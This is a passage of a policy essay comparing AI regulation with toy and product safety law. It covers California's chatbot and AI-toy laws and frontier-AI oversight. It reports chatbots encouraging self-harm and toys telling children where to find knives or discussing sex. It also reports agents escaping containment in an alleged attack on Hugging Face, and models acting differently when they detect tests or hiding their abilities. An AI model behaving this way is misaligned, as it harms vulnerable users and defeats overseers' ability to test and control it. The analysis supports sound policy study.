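All three federal proposals would override state laws. Toy makers largely obtained the same thing in 2008. The FRONTIER Act would displace the rules on catastrophic risk in SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, but would leave states free to protect minors and to regulate how people use AI. A single national rule would spare developers from conflicting deadlines, such as California's 15 days and New York's 72 hours. It would also end the state experiments that produced the federal bill's main ideas. That loss would matter less under the FRONTIER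 Act, which would let an agency tighten the requirements, than under Anthropic's draft, which would leave that to Congress.

On November 19, 2026, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and said the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. New York's law takes effect on January 1 unless Congress overrides it first.

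## Chatbots and AI toys: laws prompted by harm to children, 2024 to 2026

The laws on companion chatbots, AI programs that people talk to as friends or partners, followed the deaths of particular teenagers, whereas SB 53 and the other laws on frontier models rested mainly on forecasts. Bereaved parents publicly argued for safeguards, much as the Hamsmith campaign had for button batteries. California then went further and banned a whole class of toys.

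### What the lawsuits allege

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversation with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where users talk to fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. According to *SB 867*, a fact sheet from the California advocacy group Children Now, she claims that the company used addictive design and inappropriate content to draw her son in, and that the chatbot encouraged him to "come home" seconds before he died.

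The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 867* (2026), an analysis for California legislators, reprints some of the messages from a newspaper. When Setzer wrote that he thought about suicide, the chatbot stayed in character and answered that it would not let him hurt himself. On his last night he asked what it would think if he came home right then, and it replied, "please do, my sweet king". That exchange does not mention suicide, so the claim that the chatbot encouraged his suicide depends on reading it together with the earlier ones. State Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote two of California's laws on chatbots, said that the chatbot could not offer empathy or the resources the boy needed. The excerpts contain no referral to a crisis line, which supports his point about resources better than his point about empathy.

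In May 2025 a federal judge let most of Garcia's case proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Garcia testified to a Senate subcommittee that September. Character.AI and Google, which she had also sued, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbot caused her son's death.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in August. The committee's analysis quotes a message in which ChatGPT called it "wise" to avoid telling his mother about his pain, and reports that the chatbot also gave him practical advice about suicide. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT is to blame. In a third case, a Texas family alleged that a chatbot encouraged their autistic 17-year-old to cut himself and expressed sympathy for children who kill their parents.

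The messages are good evidence of what the chatbots produced, but not of what would have happened without them. Nobody can separate a chatbot's influence from that of depression or isolation as clearly as a surgeon can trace a child's injury to two magnets clamped across the bowel. Chatbots are also so common that some teenagers who die by suicide will have used one whether or not it contributed. California's pediatricians cited a survey in which 33 percent of young people used AI companions for social interaction. No hospital sample like NEISS exists to test for a wider effect.

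However, OpenAI conceded part of the mechanism in August 2025, when it acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. Lonely teenagers are likely to have such conversations. *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, the yearly toy safety report of the consumer group US PIRG Education Fund, quotes OpenAI's statement (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025).

### What SB 243 requires

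Padilla and Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 243 in January 2025, eleven months after Setzer's death. Tech.co's *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots* reports that the bill drew more attention after Raine's death and after news of internal Meta documents about "romantic" chats with children. Governor Newsom signed it on October 13, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

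Anyone who offers a companion chatbot in California must:

- tell users that it is artificial, if a reasonable person might take it for a human;
- maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users to a crisis service if they express such thoughts;
- warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors;
- report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, starting in July 2027.

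If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must also tell the user that they are talking to AI, and at least every three hours it must repeat this and suggest a break. It must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. A person injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees, and actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

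Companies had already announced much of this. In October 2024, Character.AI said that it would direct users who mentioned self-harm to a suicide hotline, remind users that the characters were not real people, and notify them after an hour of use. The three-hour reminder in SB 243 is therefore less demanding than what the company promised a year earlier. OpenAI announced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers just before the September 2025 Senate hearing, according to a headline in the Washington Examiner's *Newsom signs bill to protect minors from ‘unregulated’ AI chatbots*. Two weeks after Newsom signed SB 243, Character.AI said it would end open-ended chats for users under 18, which goes well beyond what the law requires.

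The law added little new work for these companies. It mainly stopped them from withdrawing the safeguards, bound competitors that had promised nothing, and let injured users sue. The stricter duties apply only when a company knows a user's age, which gives it some reason not to find out. The yearly reports will include the number of crisis referrals, the first regular count of any kind in this field. However, a company that detects distress well will report more referrals than a careless one.

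OpenAI praised the law. James Steyer, head of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children and technology, called it "basically a Nothing Burger" and said the industry had watered it down, Newsday reported. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, listed regular outside audits among the bill's requirements, but the Assembly committee's account of the enacted law includes none. Technology companies and their coalitions had spent at least $2.5 million in six months lobbying against California's AI bills, according to an advocacy group's count reported in Fortune (2025).

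On the same day, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a much stricter bill that would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harmful conduct. Developers could not easily rule out such conduct, because a chatbot's answers vary. Newsom objected that the bill might amount to a ban on minors using these chatbots.

He had promised to build on SB 243 in 2026, and on September 10 he signed SB 1119, a law named after Adam Raine. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the law limits how long minors can use chatbots and requires safety plans. If a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, the company must alert the parents. OpenAI supported this bill too. Within a year, California had gone from requiring reminders and referrals to restricting how minors can use chatbots.

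### What toys with chatbots said in tests

Most early talking toys could only play recorded lines. Mattel's 2015 Hello Barbie sent a child's speech to a server, which chose a reply from thousands that writers had prepared. Newer toys connect to the kind of language model behind ChatGPT, which writes each answer itself, so the maker cannot check every line in advance.

PIRG bought four such toys in 2025. One, the Robot MINI, could not stay connected to the internet. Researchers asked the other three where to find knives, guns, matches, pills and plastic bags, and raised sex, drugs and violence, both in brief exchanges and in conversations of ten minutes to an hour. In November 2026 the group published tests of seven toys, which Daily Voice described in *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026).

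| Toy and year of report | Dangerous objects or instructions | Sexual topics |
|---|---|---|
| Curio Grok, a stuffed rocket (2025) | Where to find plastic bags | Usually changed the subject |
| Miko 3, a small robot (2025) | Where to find plastic bags and matches, with the user's age set to 5 | Usually referred the question to an adult |
| FoloToy Kumma, a teddy bear (2025) | Where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags; how to light a match | Explicit in long conversations, with new topics the researchers had not raised |
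| GoLabs AI Panda (2026) | Ten places to look for knives; how to light a match | Explicit |
| Alilo Smart AI Bunny (2026) | Where to find batteries, bleach, knives and plastic bags | Explicit, for the second year |

The panda's and the bunny's safeguards weakened as conversations went on, a fault OpenAI had already acknowledged in ChatGPT. Miko 3 avoided this problem in 2025, partly because it retained little of what had been said earlier. But it sometimes discouraged researchers from leaving, telling one that it "would feel very sad" if they left.

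Other testers found similar problems. Common Sense Media tested Grem, Bondu and Miko 3, and its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rated AI toys an "unacceptable" risk. More than a quarter of the toys' responses were unsuitable for children, according to *Child advocacy groups urge major retailers to stop AI toy sales* (Carley, 2026). *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (Klein, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media advised against the toys for children under 5 and urged "extreme caution" from 6 to 13. NBC News got a plush cat, the Contixo AI Pixie-Paw, to describe historical atrocities in graphic detail, according to *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents* (Tangermann, 2026).

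These tests show that the toys can produce such answers, but they are much weaker evidence of how often a child would hear one. The testers were adults trying to make the safeguards fail, and PIRG acknowledged that a child was unlikely to ask about sex the way its researchers had. The toys could also answer the same question differently the next time. Common Sense Media's "more than a quarter" is a share of replies to its own questions, so it does not measure the rate in ordinary play. But a five-year-old might well ask where the matches are during ordinary play.

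The toy maker and the model's supplier share responsibility for a bad answer. OpenAI does not allow children under 13 to use its models, but it lets toy companies build on them if they keep minors safe. In March 2026 PIRG found more than 20 toys that ran on such models. Da Costa's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT* reports that PIRG's researchers built their own teddy bear chatbots in 15 minutes, and that the major AI companies asked developers for little more than an email address and a credit card. Changing the supplier would not have been enough to fix Kumma, which gave its explicit answers while running OpenAI's GPT-4o and its detailed instructions for lighting a match while running a Mistral model. The Assembly committee's analysis quotes the match instructions after describing the bear as running on GPT-4o, and does not mention the change of model.

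Bad publicity led some makers to improve their toys. After the 2025 report, OpenAI suspended FoloToy's access and FoloToy paused sales, according to the Ars Technica article *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. A year later, PIRG found that FoloToy's Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. Alilo promised a "rigorous and detailed review" in December 2025, but its bunny failed again. Kumma's improvement shows that better safeguards were possible with existing technology, but nothing except bad publicity obliged companies to install them.

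### Why the toy standard does not cover conversation

An AI toy must meet the federal toy standard, F963, like any other toy, but F963 deals with physical hazards. Laboratories can test for these by dropping a toy or pulling at its seams, but the standard has no test for what a toy says. It therefore requires the Alilo bunny's own batteries to be locked away but does not prevent the bunny's chatbot from suggesting where a child might find loose ones.

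The industry describes the standard the same way. In a statement it reaffirmed in October 2025, the Toy Association says that more than 100 standards and tests ensure "the physical safety of children at play". For connected toys, it points to the federal law on children's online privacy and to separate ASTM guidance. The privacy law limits what a company may do with a recording of a child's voice but does not govern what the toy says in reply.

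Extending F963 to conversation would be difficult. The CPSA defines a risk of injury as a risk of death, personal injury, or serious or frequent illness. Telling a child where to find knives might fit that definition, but a sexual conversation or an unhealthy attachment fits it less easily. A committee would also need to set a pass mark for a product that answers differently each time and that its maker can change over the internet after testing.

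The separate guidance is ASTM F3463, a safety guide for connected consumer products. ASTM International's *ASTM Revises Connected Consumer Products Standard* reports that the committee revised the guide to cover AI. Under the guide, makers, importers and retailers should design for safety, assess a product before sale, test its software and collect data on incidents. Laboratories can use the guide when evaluating products, and regulators can promote it where no specific rule exists.

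F3463 applies to everything from smart home devices to autonomous robots, and the hazards ASTM lists are mostly malfunctions, misunderstandings and weak cybersecurity. It is a guide, which in ASTM's system means that it offers information and options without prescribing a course of action. A toy maker could follow it and still have no agreed limit on how often a toy bear may discuss knives, or agreed rule for how long a tester should keep asking. Congress could make F963 binding in 2008 because it already contained limits and tests, but California's legislature had nothing similar to adopt from F3463.

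### SB 867, a ban without a standard

California instead banned toys that include a companion chatbot. SB 867, which Newsom signed on the same day as the law named after Raine, prohibits anyone from making these toys, selling them, or holding them for sale from January 1, 2027, until the law expires on January 1, 2031.

The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs, and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. It exempts ordinary voice-controlled speakers and video game characters that discuss only the game. It defines a toy as a physical product designed, marketed or manufactured for play by children under 16.

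By March 2026 an amendment had widened that last definition to children under 18. Critics said it could cover tutoring tools and other products that are not toys. The Assembly met part of the complaint by lowering the age to 16 and limiting the bill to physical products. It also added the word "marketed" to the definition, which in the June version had depended on what the manufacturer designed or intended. The addition matters because many Amazon listings promoted AI toys for children as young as 3 while giving an age setting of 16 to 18. Sellers of magnet sets had relied on age labels in much the same way. California's retailers asked to be liable only if they knowingly sold a banned toy, but the final text does not include this condition.

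The Senate approved the bill 39 to 0 and the Assembly approved it 74 to 1, according to *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla.

Children Now, the bill's sponsor, wrote that young children often credit a talking machine with human knowledge and intentions, and may follow its advice. The state's pediatricians warned of emotional dependence on a product that imitates friendship. Padilla said the pause would give lawmakers time to write proper protections. However, the supporters' evidence of serious harm came from teenagers using chatbots on screens, and their evidence about toys came from researchers' tests. The committee's analysis does not cite a child hurt by a talking toy, so California acted at a much earlier stage than Congress had with magnets or batteries.

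The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, argues against the ban in *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026). It objects that the law treats a toy with good filters and parental controls the same as one with none, so makers have no reason to compete on safety. Toy law normally identifies a hazard and sets a limit, and the foundation wanted this law to do the same. It also predicted that in 2031 lawmakers would be no closer to a standard and would have less experience to draw on. PIRG itself acknowledges that chatbots may help children learn, and Kumma's improvement shows that a toy can get safer while it is on sale.

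The prediction about 2031 is the most serious objection, because SB 867 does not assign anyone to write a standard, and its ban will end on the set date whether or not one exists. Reese's Law, by contrast, gave the Commission a year to issue a standard. Toy makers do have a reason to write one, since a credible test would be their best argument against extending the ban. The foundation's point about lost experience is weaker, because companies can still sell these toys in most other places and researchers can still test them.

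Enforcement may also be uneven. SB 867 relies on SB 243's private lawsuits, so a person must show an injury to sue, and no inspector is responsible for checking shops. The definition is also open to dispute. A maker could remove a toy's memory (Miko 3 had almost none in 2025) and claim that the toy cannot sustain a relationship. A court would then have to decide whether a robot that calls itself a child's friend and companion still meets the definition.

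### Congress, other states and Amazon

Since 2008, federal law has limited states' power to regulate toys, but only for risks that the federal standard, F963, addresses. F963 does not cover conversation with a toy, so the limit probably does not apply to SB 867.

Federal agencies and legislators have mostly gathered information and made proposals. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered OpenAI and six other companies to report how their chatbots may affect children and teenagers. The next month Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal announced the GUARD Act, which would ban companion chatbots for minors. The ban would go further than anything California has passed. Blumenthal had earlier led the Senate version of Reese's Law with Marsha Blackburn.

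In November 2025, two months before SB 243 took effect, New York began requiring chatbot companies to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts. *AI toys are facing trouble this holiday season* (Coleman, 2026) reported in December that governors as well as retailers were cracking down on the toys.

On November 23, 2026, more than 150 groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling chatbot toys until independent tests showed them to be safe. Rachel Franz of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, said they had turned to retailers because the government had been too slow. By December 2, a month before California's ban, Amazon had removed most of the toys nationwide, including products from Miko, Curio and Alilo, but eBay had not followed.

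Amazon now requires brands that sell AI toys to get its approval and meet extra safety and privacy rules, according to *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026). For many makers, that approval may matter more than any state law. Franz complained that Amazon had not explained how it would decide on approvals, and asked it to bring in child development experts.

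## Where the comparison with consumer products holds and where it fails

The binding rules on toys, magnets and batteries depended on four conditions. Someone could count the injuries, a laboratory could measure the hazard, a committee had already written a standard, and an agency could enforce it. No product met all four perfectly. In 2007, for example, the Commission had too few members to make any rule. Frontier AI meets them less well. A more basic difference is that a catastrophic AI failure might not leave time to protect others, as regulators usually can after a toy hurts one child.

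### Countable harm

NEISS can estimate the national total of product injuries because the Commission picks the participating hospitals at random, and staff record injuries whether or not a journalist hears of them. Nothing similar exists for AI. The AI Incident Database collects cases that people submit, mostly from news articles, and the OECD's monitor gathers cases from the news automatically. Both can show that a kind of failure has happened and often how. But neither can give a rate, because they count only reported cases, and a rise may only mean that reporters have become more interested. The Commission's files of individual complaints have the same weakness.

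California's SB 53 now requires large developers to report each "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The report gives the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether the incident arose from the developer's internal use of a model. The public cannot request these reports, but the office must summarize them for the legislature every year. The first summary is due on January 1, 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

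That summary may leave out the best-known incident of 2026, the July attack on Hugging Face, which Pho reported was not covered by SB 53. An earlier draft might have covered it. *SB 53* (2025), a July 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, shows that the bill then covered any loss of control that caused death, injury, or financial or property damage. The final text dropped property damage. OpenAI reported the attack to the European Union's AI Office, but Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, warned that Europe's rules may not cover future incidents.

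The largest count so far comes from a lawsuit that Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, filed against OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. According to his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all of them. Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes* (2026) reported the suit's claim that the company had disclosed only 28. OpenAI had released some of these in batches, such as the six in CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*.

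No court has tested these allegations, but the dispute resembles the one over complaints about Magnetix. In both cases, the company knew far more about the hazard than the government did.

Even if the count of 80 is accurate, the rate at which OpenAI lost control depends on how many comparable tests it ran. The rate would be one in 100 if it ran 8,000 tests and one in 100,000 if it ran eight million. The count also covers only one developer, and "lost control" could describe anything from a brief connection to the internet to the Hugging Face attack, which lasted two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents.

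Investigators can trace causes more easily in AI incidents than in consumer product injuries. A developer can log every command an agent issues and rerun the same test, while a surgeon who removes two magnets from a patient often cannot tell which product they came from. But the developer owns the logs, so they help only if the developer reads them. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

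### A measurable limit

Any competent laboratory can measure a magnet's flux index. The Commission's figures for 5 mm balls changed between its two rules, but both were far above the limit of 50, so the change did not affect whether the balls met it.

The closest equivalent in AI law is the amount of computing used to train a model, such as the 10²⁶ operations in SB 53. Outsiders can only estimate this number, and it is a poor guide to what a model can do, much as a toy's weight is a poor guide to its magnets. Developers therefore rely on capability tests, in which a model attempts part of a dangerous task, such as breaking into a computer or planning a laboratory procedure.

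The result depends on the tester as well as the model. A clearer prompt, better software tools or more time can turn a failure into a success, and so can repetition. If a model succeeds in a share *p* of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 1 percent of attempts. A tester who tries ten times has only about a 10 percent chance of seeing it succeed, while an attacker who tries 500 times has a 99 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The tester could therefore pass the model in good faith and be wrong about what a patient attacker could do with it.

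A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, whereas a magnet's pull is the same whether or not anyone is measuring it. Some models' written reasoning includes remarks that a task looks like an evaluation. If a model behaves more cautiously in those cases, it will look safer in the laboratory than it is in use. A model could also, in principle, hide an ability on purpose.

An imprecise limit can still be useful. The toy committee used a crude method to set its magnet limit, but it started from products known to have hurt someone. AI developers have no collection of models known to have helped cause a mass killing, so they have to guess where the danger begins, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.

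Containment may be easier to specify than capability. UL 4200A tests whether the battery compartment stays shut, not how badly a battery can burn a child. For frontier models, regulators could similarly test whether an agent can escape the environment where the developer runs it and how quickly the developer notices. Bonta's complaint is largely about such failures. It alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from experimental models, ran them in a flawed environment, and ignored or missed signs of earlier escapes.

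A containment test would go out of date much faster than a drop test, though, because models get better at hacking from one year to the next, while toddlers' ability to open remote controls stays the same.

### A standard ready to adopt

The toy standard F963 already contained limits and test methods when Congress made it law, but the best-known AI standards mostly describe how an organization should manage risk. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, covers the policies, responsibilities and reviews a company should have for its AI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. A company could follow both and still not know what level of hacking ability in a model calls for stronger containment.

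The European Union came closest to the product approach. It asked its standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write technical standards for the AI Act, and companies that follow the approved standards are presumed to comply with the matching parts of the law. The standards bodies missed their original deadline of April 2025. The standards also mainly cover high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, so the EU has relied on its code of practice for frontier models.

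Even a good standard needs a way to change. ARI, an advocacy group that wants stricter AI laws, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* that the law cannot keep up with the technology. Under SB 53, an agency recommends changes to key definitions each year, but only the legislature can make them. The bill's July 2025 draft would have let the attorney general update one important definition, "large developer", by regulation.

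ARI's argument is about what would happen if Congress copied SB 53. A federal law can take years to amend even when most people agree on the change, but ARI thinks California, which passes hundreds of bills a year, could probably amend its own law when needed. So far the state has moved fairly quickly. Newsom ordered a review two months after the Hugging Face attack, and his office published recommendations on November 18, 2026. For comparison, the toy committee took nine months to write its first magnet requirements.

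But these are only recommendations, and SB 53 has no mechanism like the automatic updates to F963. The text that can change fastest under SB 53 is a developer's own framework, because the developer writes the new version and the state then enforces it.

California has meanwhile created inspectors before it has a standard for them to apply. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), one recent law, SB 813, sets up a system of independent organizations that can assess AI models, and another, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors. Starting with the inspectors makes some sense, because independent testing of toys also had to wait until the Commission had accepted laboratories. In July 2025 the Assembly committee proposed delaying SB 53's audits until 2030 so that enough auditors would exist.

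Toy laboratories test against a written safety standard, ASTM F963, but AI auditors have no comparable standard and can do little more than check whether a developer has followed its own framework. The November recommendations would have the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment, but someone would still have to write the tests.

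### An agency able to act

The bodies that receive information about dangerous AI have very different powers from one another and from the Commission.

| Body | What it receives | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| CPSC | Hospital data, complaints and company reports | Write rules, seek recalls and penalties, and stop imports with customs |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | Review them and report to the legislature |
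| California attorney general | Answers to subpoenas | Ask a court for penalties and orders |
| EU AI Office | Reports of serious incidents | Demand information, seek fines, and restrict or withdraw a model |
| US Commerce Department's AI center | Access to models, by agreement with developers | Test them |

California divides powers awkwardly, because the agency that receives the reports cannot order a developer to do anything. ARI points out that SB 53 would not require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk even if the company had found it in a model already in use. The Commission can at least seek a recall in a comparable case. Bonta sued under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are much older than SB 53.

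The November recommendations would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. To use that power well, officials would have to judge within hours whether a model was dangerous. The Commission's history suggests that legal authority alone is not enough. In 2005 it had the authority to investigate complaints about Magnetix but lacked the resources to follow up on most of them.

The Commission has hundreds of employees and its own laboratory. The Office of Emergency Services mainly handles disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, so it needs new expertise to assess AI incidents, and AI developers want to hire the same people. For example, among the contributors to the Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and others, Michael Chen now works at the Office of Emergency Services, while Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has gone to Anthropic and Dean Ball, an adviser on the report, has gone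 to OpenAI. Three moves don't establish a trend, but developers can usually pay more than a state agency.

### Whether to act before a disaster

Product regulators learned slowly, and children were hurt as a result. The current rule on magnet sets came 22 years after the Commission's investigators documented a child's injury. But each failure was limited, and lawmakers could still correct the rule afterward. They might not have that chance after an engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of control over AI systems. Bonta's complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees who see a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

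A good record so far is weak evidence against this. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is the same every year, and four years pass without one. At the 95 percent confidence level, that record rules out only yearly chances above about 53 percent, because even at 53 percent, four safe years in a row would happen about 5 percent of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). The true chance is probably far lower, but we can't tell from the record how much lower. The record is also weak evidence about the risk from next year's models, which will be more capable.

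The kind of analysis that supported the second magnet rule would not settle the matter either. If a disaster that would kill a million people has a one in 10,000 chance of happening each year, the expected toll is 100 deaths a year, or $1.3 billion at $13 million per death. If the chance is one in ten million, the expected cost is $1.3 million a year. An expensive rule would be worth its cost in the first case but not in the second, and regulators cannot use injury data to determine which probability is closer to the truth.

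Yoshua Bengio's *International AI Safety Report*, which the Assembly committee quoted, warns that early measures based on limited evidence might prove ineffective or unnecessary. But waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared, or even "make mitigation impossible", if AI abilities suddenly improve. Ziosi and colleagues, writing for Carnegie, call this the "evidence dilemma".

Newsom argued for more evidence when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. He agreed that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", but he objected to a solution that was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". According to the committee's summary, other critics thought there was too little evidence to justify any regulation and feared that early safeguards would hold back innovation. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber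 of Progress, opposed even SB 53.

The Commission's early years give these critics some support. Some of its rules made it look foolish, which left it with few allies when Congress cut back its powers in 1981. A regulator that starts with badly chosen rules may lose the authority it needs to make more serious ones.

However, waiting does not produce evidence unless someone collects it. By 1970, household products had been hurting people for generations, but no reliable source of injury data existed. The Carnegie report defends SB 53 on this ground, as a way to make companies disclose what they know so that later laws can rest on more than forecasts. The expert group that Newsom appointed after the veto also looked for evidence other than past disasters. Its report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), drew on empirical research, historical analysis and simulations. It also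 warned, in a passage that ARI quotes, that tobacco companies had distorted public understanding despite the available evidence, so someone independent has to check what companies disclose.

This compromise works only if the law gives regulators useful evidence, and SB 53 did not require a report on the Hugging Face attack. Such near misses are AI's closest equivalent to the repeated, limited injuries that product regulators learned from. Investigators could learn from them how agents escape and why monitoring fails, and much of that would apply to more powerful models. They would learn less about other dangers. A model could almost help someone make a pathogen without anyone noticing. An agent that escapes to finish a hacking exercise may also be easier to catch than one that is trying to hide.

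The amount of evidence a law needs should also depend on how harmful a mistake would be. Reporting near misses, monitoring test environments and keeping a way to shut down a model are fairly cheap for a large developer, and a legislature can repeal these requirements if they prove useless. They are therefore easy to defend without a good estimate of the chance of catastrophe. The November recommendations also include a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. A strict cap could delay valuable research, and no count of past incidents could show in advance that it was worthwhile, so its supporters have to persuade people that their forecasts are sound.

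### When incidents change the law

In *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* (2014), Duke University historian Edward Balleisen listed conditions that make reform after a crisis more likely to be significant than cosmetic. One is that officials had already invested in a proposal that opponents had blocked. It also helps if the harm is severe, with recognizable victims and villains, if people feel that it could happen to them, if someone tells a persuasive story about it, and if several crises follow one another.

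Reese's Law fits most of this list. The victims were small children, and most parents had a remote control at home. Trista Hamsmith told the story well, and the toy standard already specified how to secure a battery compartment.

The AI incidents of 2026 fit the pattern only in part. They came as a series, and California had a blocked reform to return to. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reported that Newsom asked for recommendations on outside evaluators and on a "kill switch", which had been part of the bill he vetoed. But the Hugging Face attack physically harmed no one, and most people had probably never used the company's services. The teenagers' deaths described in the chatbot lawsuits fit the pattern much better, which may be why California tightened its chatbot laws within a year.

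The explanation legislators accept for the incident also affects which rules they write. If a rogue AI hacked Hugging Face, the natural response is to limit what models can do. In his complaint, Bonta dismisses that account as "science fiction fantasies" and blames a company that tested dangerous models carelessly, which would support rules on containment and supervision. Both accounts may be partly true, and a legislature that hears just one could address only part of the problem.

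Balleisen noted that reform after a crisis often takes a decade or more, because causes are hard to establish and policies are hard to write. The binding rule on button batteries came 13 years after the poison-center studies. Congress passed the CPSIA only 14 months after the first hearing on Magnetix, but it already had a standard, F963, to adopt. If AI reform took a decade, a law could take effect several generations of models after the incident that prompted it.

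The link between crises and regulation has exceptions in both directions. *Recalibrating risk* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017) suggests that mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy may not have produced significant regulatory change. The Acid Rain Program of 1990, like SB 53, became law without a preceding crisis. The研究 mostly covers crises that were followed by regulatory change, because the researchers wanted to know how such change happens. It is therefore a better guide to the form that reforms take than to how often disasters lead to them. Its cases are also oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes, not consumer products.

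### When incidents lead to the wrong rule

Thomas Birkland, a political scientist at North Carolina State University, has studied how disasters put problems on the political agenda. *Thomas A. Birkland*, a profile of his work, reports that his early research found that attention to a problem grows with news coverage and the extent of the damage. He later proposed that governments learn from disasters by accumulating experience from earlier ones. That describes toy safety quite well, but it is discouraging for anyone hoping to prevent the first AI catastrophe, because governments would have no earlier ones to learn from.

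Attention can also produce bad reforms. Birkland (2009), in *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era*, argues that this happened after the September 11, 2001 attacks. Firefighters and other emergency workers in New York and at the Pentagon had responded reasonably well, and the more plausible failures were in areas like intelligence and immigration control. Yet Congress moved the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) into the new Department of Homeland Security, and the government shifted its attention from natural hazards to terrorism. Small cities received money for equipment to deal with chemical and nuclear attacks, while programs to limit damage from floods and storms lost support. Birkland concludes that the changes left the country significantly less able to cope with natural disasters, an ability that Hurricane Katrina tested in 2005.

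The evidence for that conclusion is imperfect. Birkland acknowledges that Katrina might have overwhelmed even the earlier, better-run FEMA, and that the agency had begun to decline before the attacks, when the Bush administration ended a program that helped communities prepare. But his account of how policymakers chose the wrong remedy does not depend on Katrina.

The lead recalls of 2007 resulted mainly from a failure of enforcement, but Congress responded partly with testing requirements that burdened small toy makers the most. The comparable danger for AI is that the hacks of 2026 draw all the attention to escaped agents. A government could then build a good system for reporting escapes but neglect the risk that a model working as intended helps someone make a biological weapon.

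Balleisen's slides suggest reducing this risk with a permanent, independent body that has the money and legal authority to investigate crises properly. He cites the Dutch Safety Board and the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents. The NTSB cannot write rules or fine anyone, and federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. Companies still have reasons to be cautious with it, but less to fear from it than from a prosecutor. Such an investigator might have got a fuller account of the 80 incidents than Bonta did, since every detail OpenAI gave him could help the state's case against the company.
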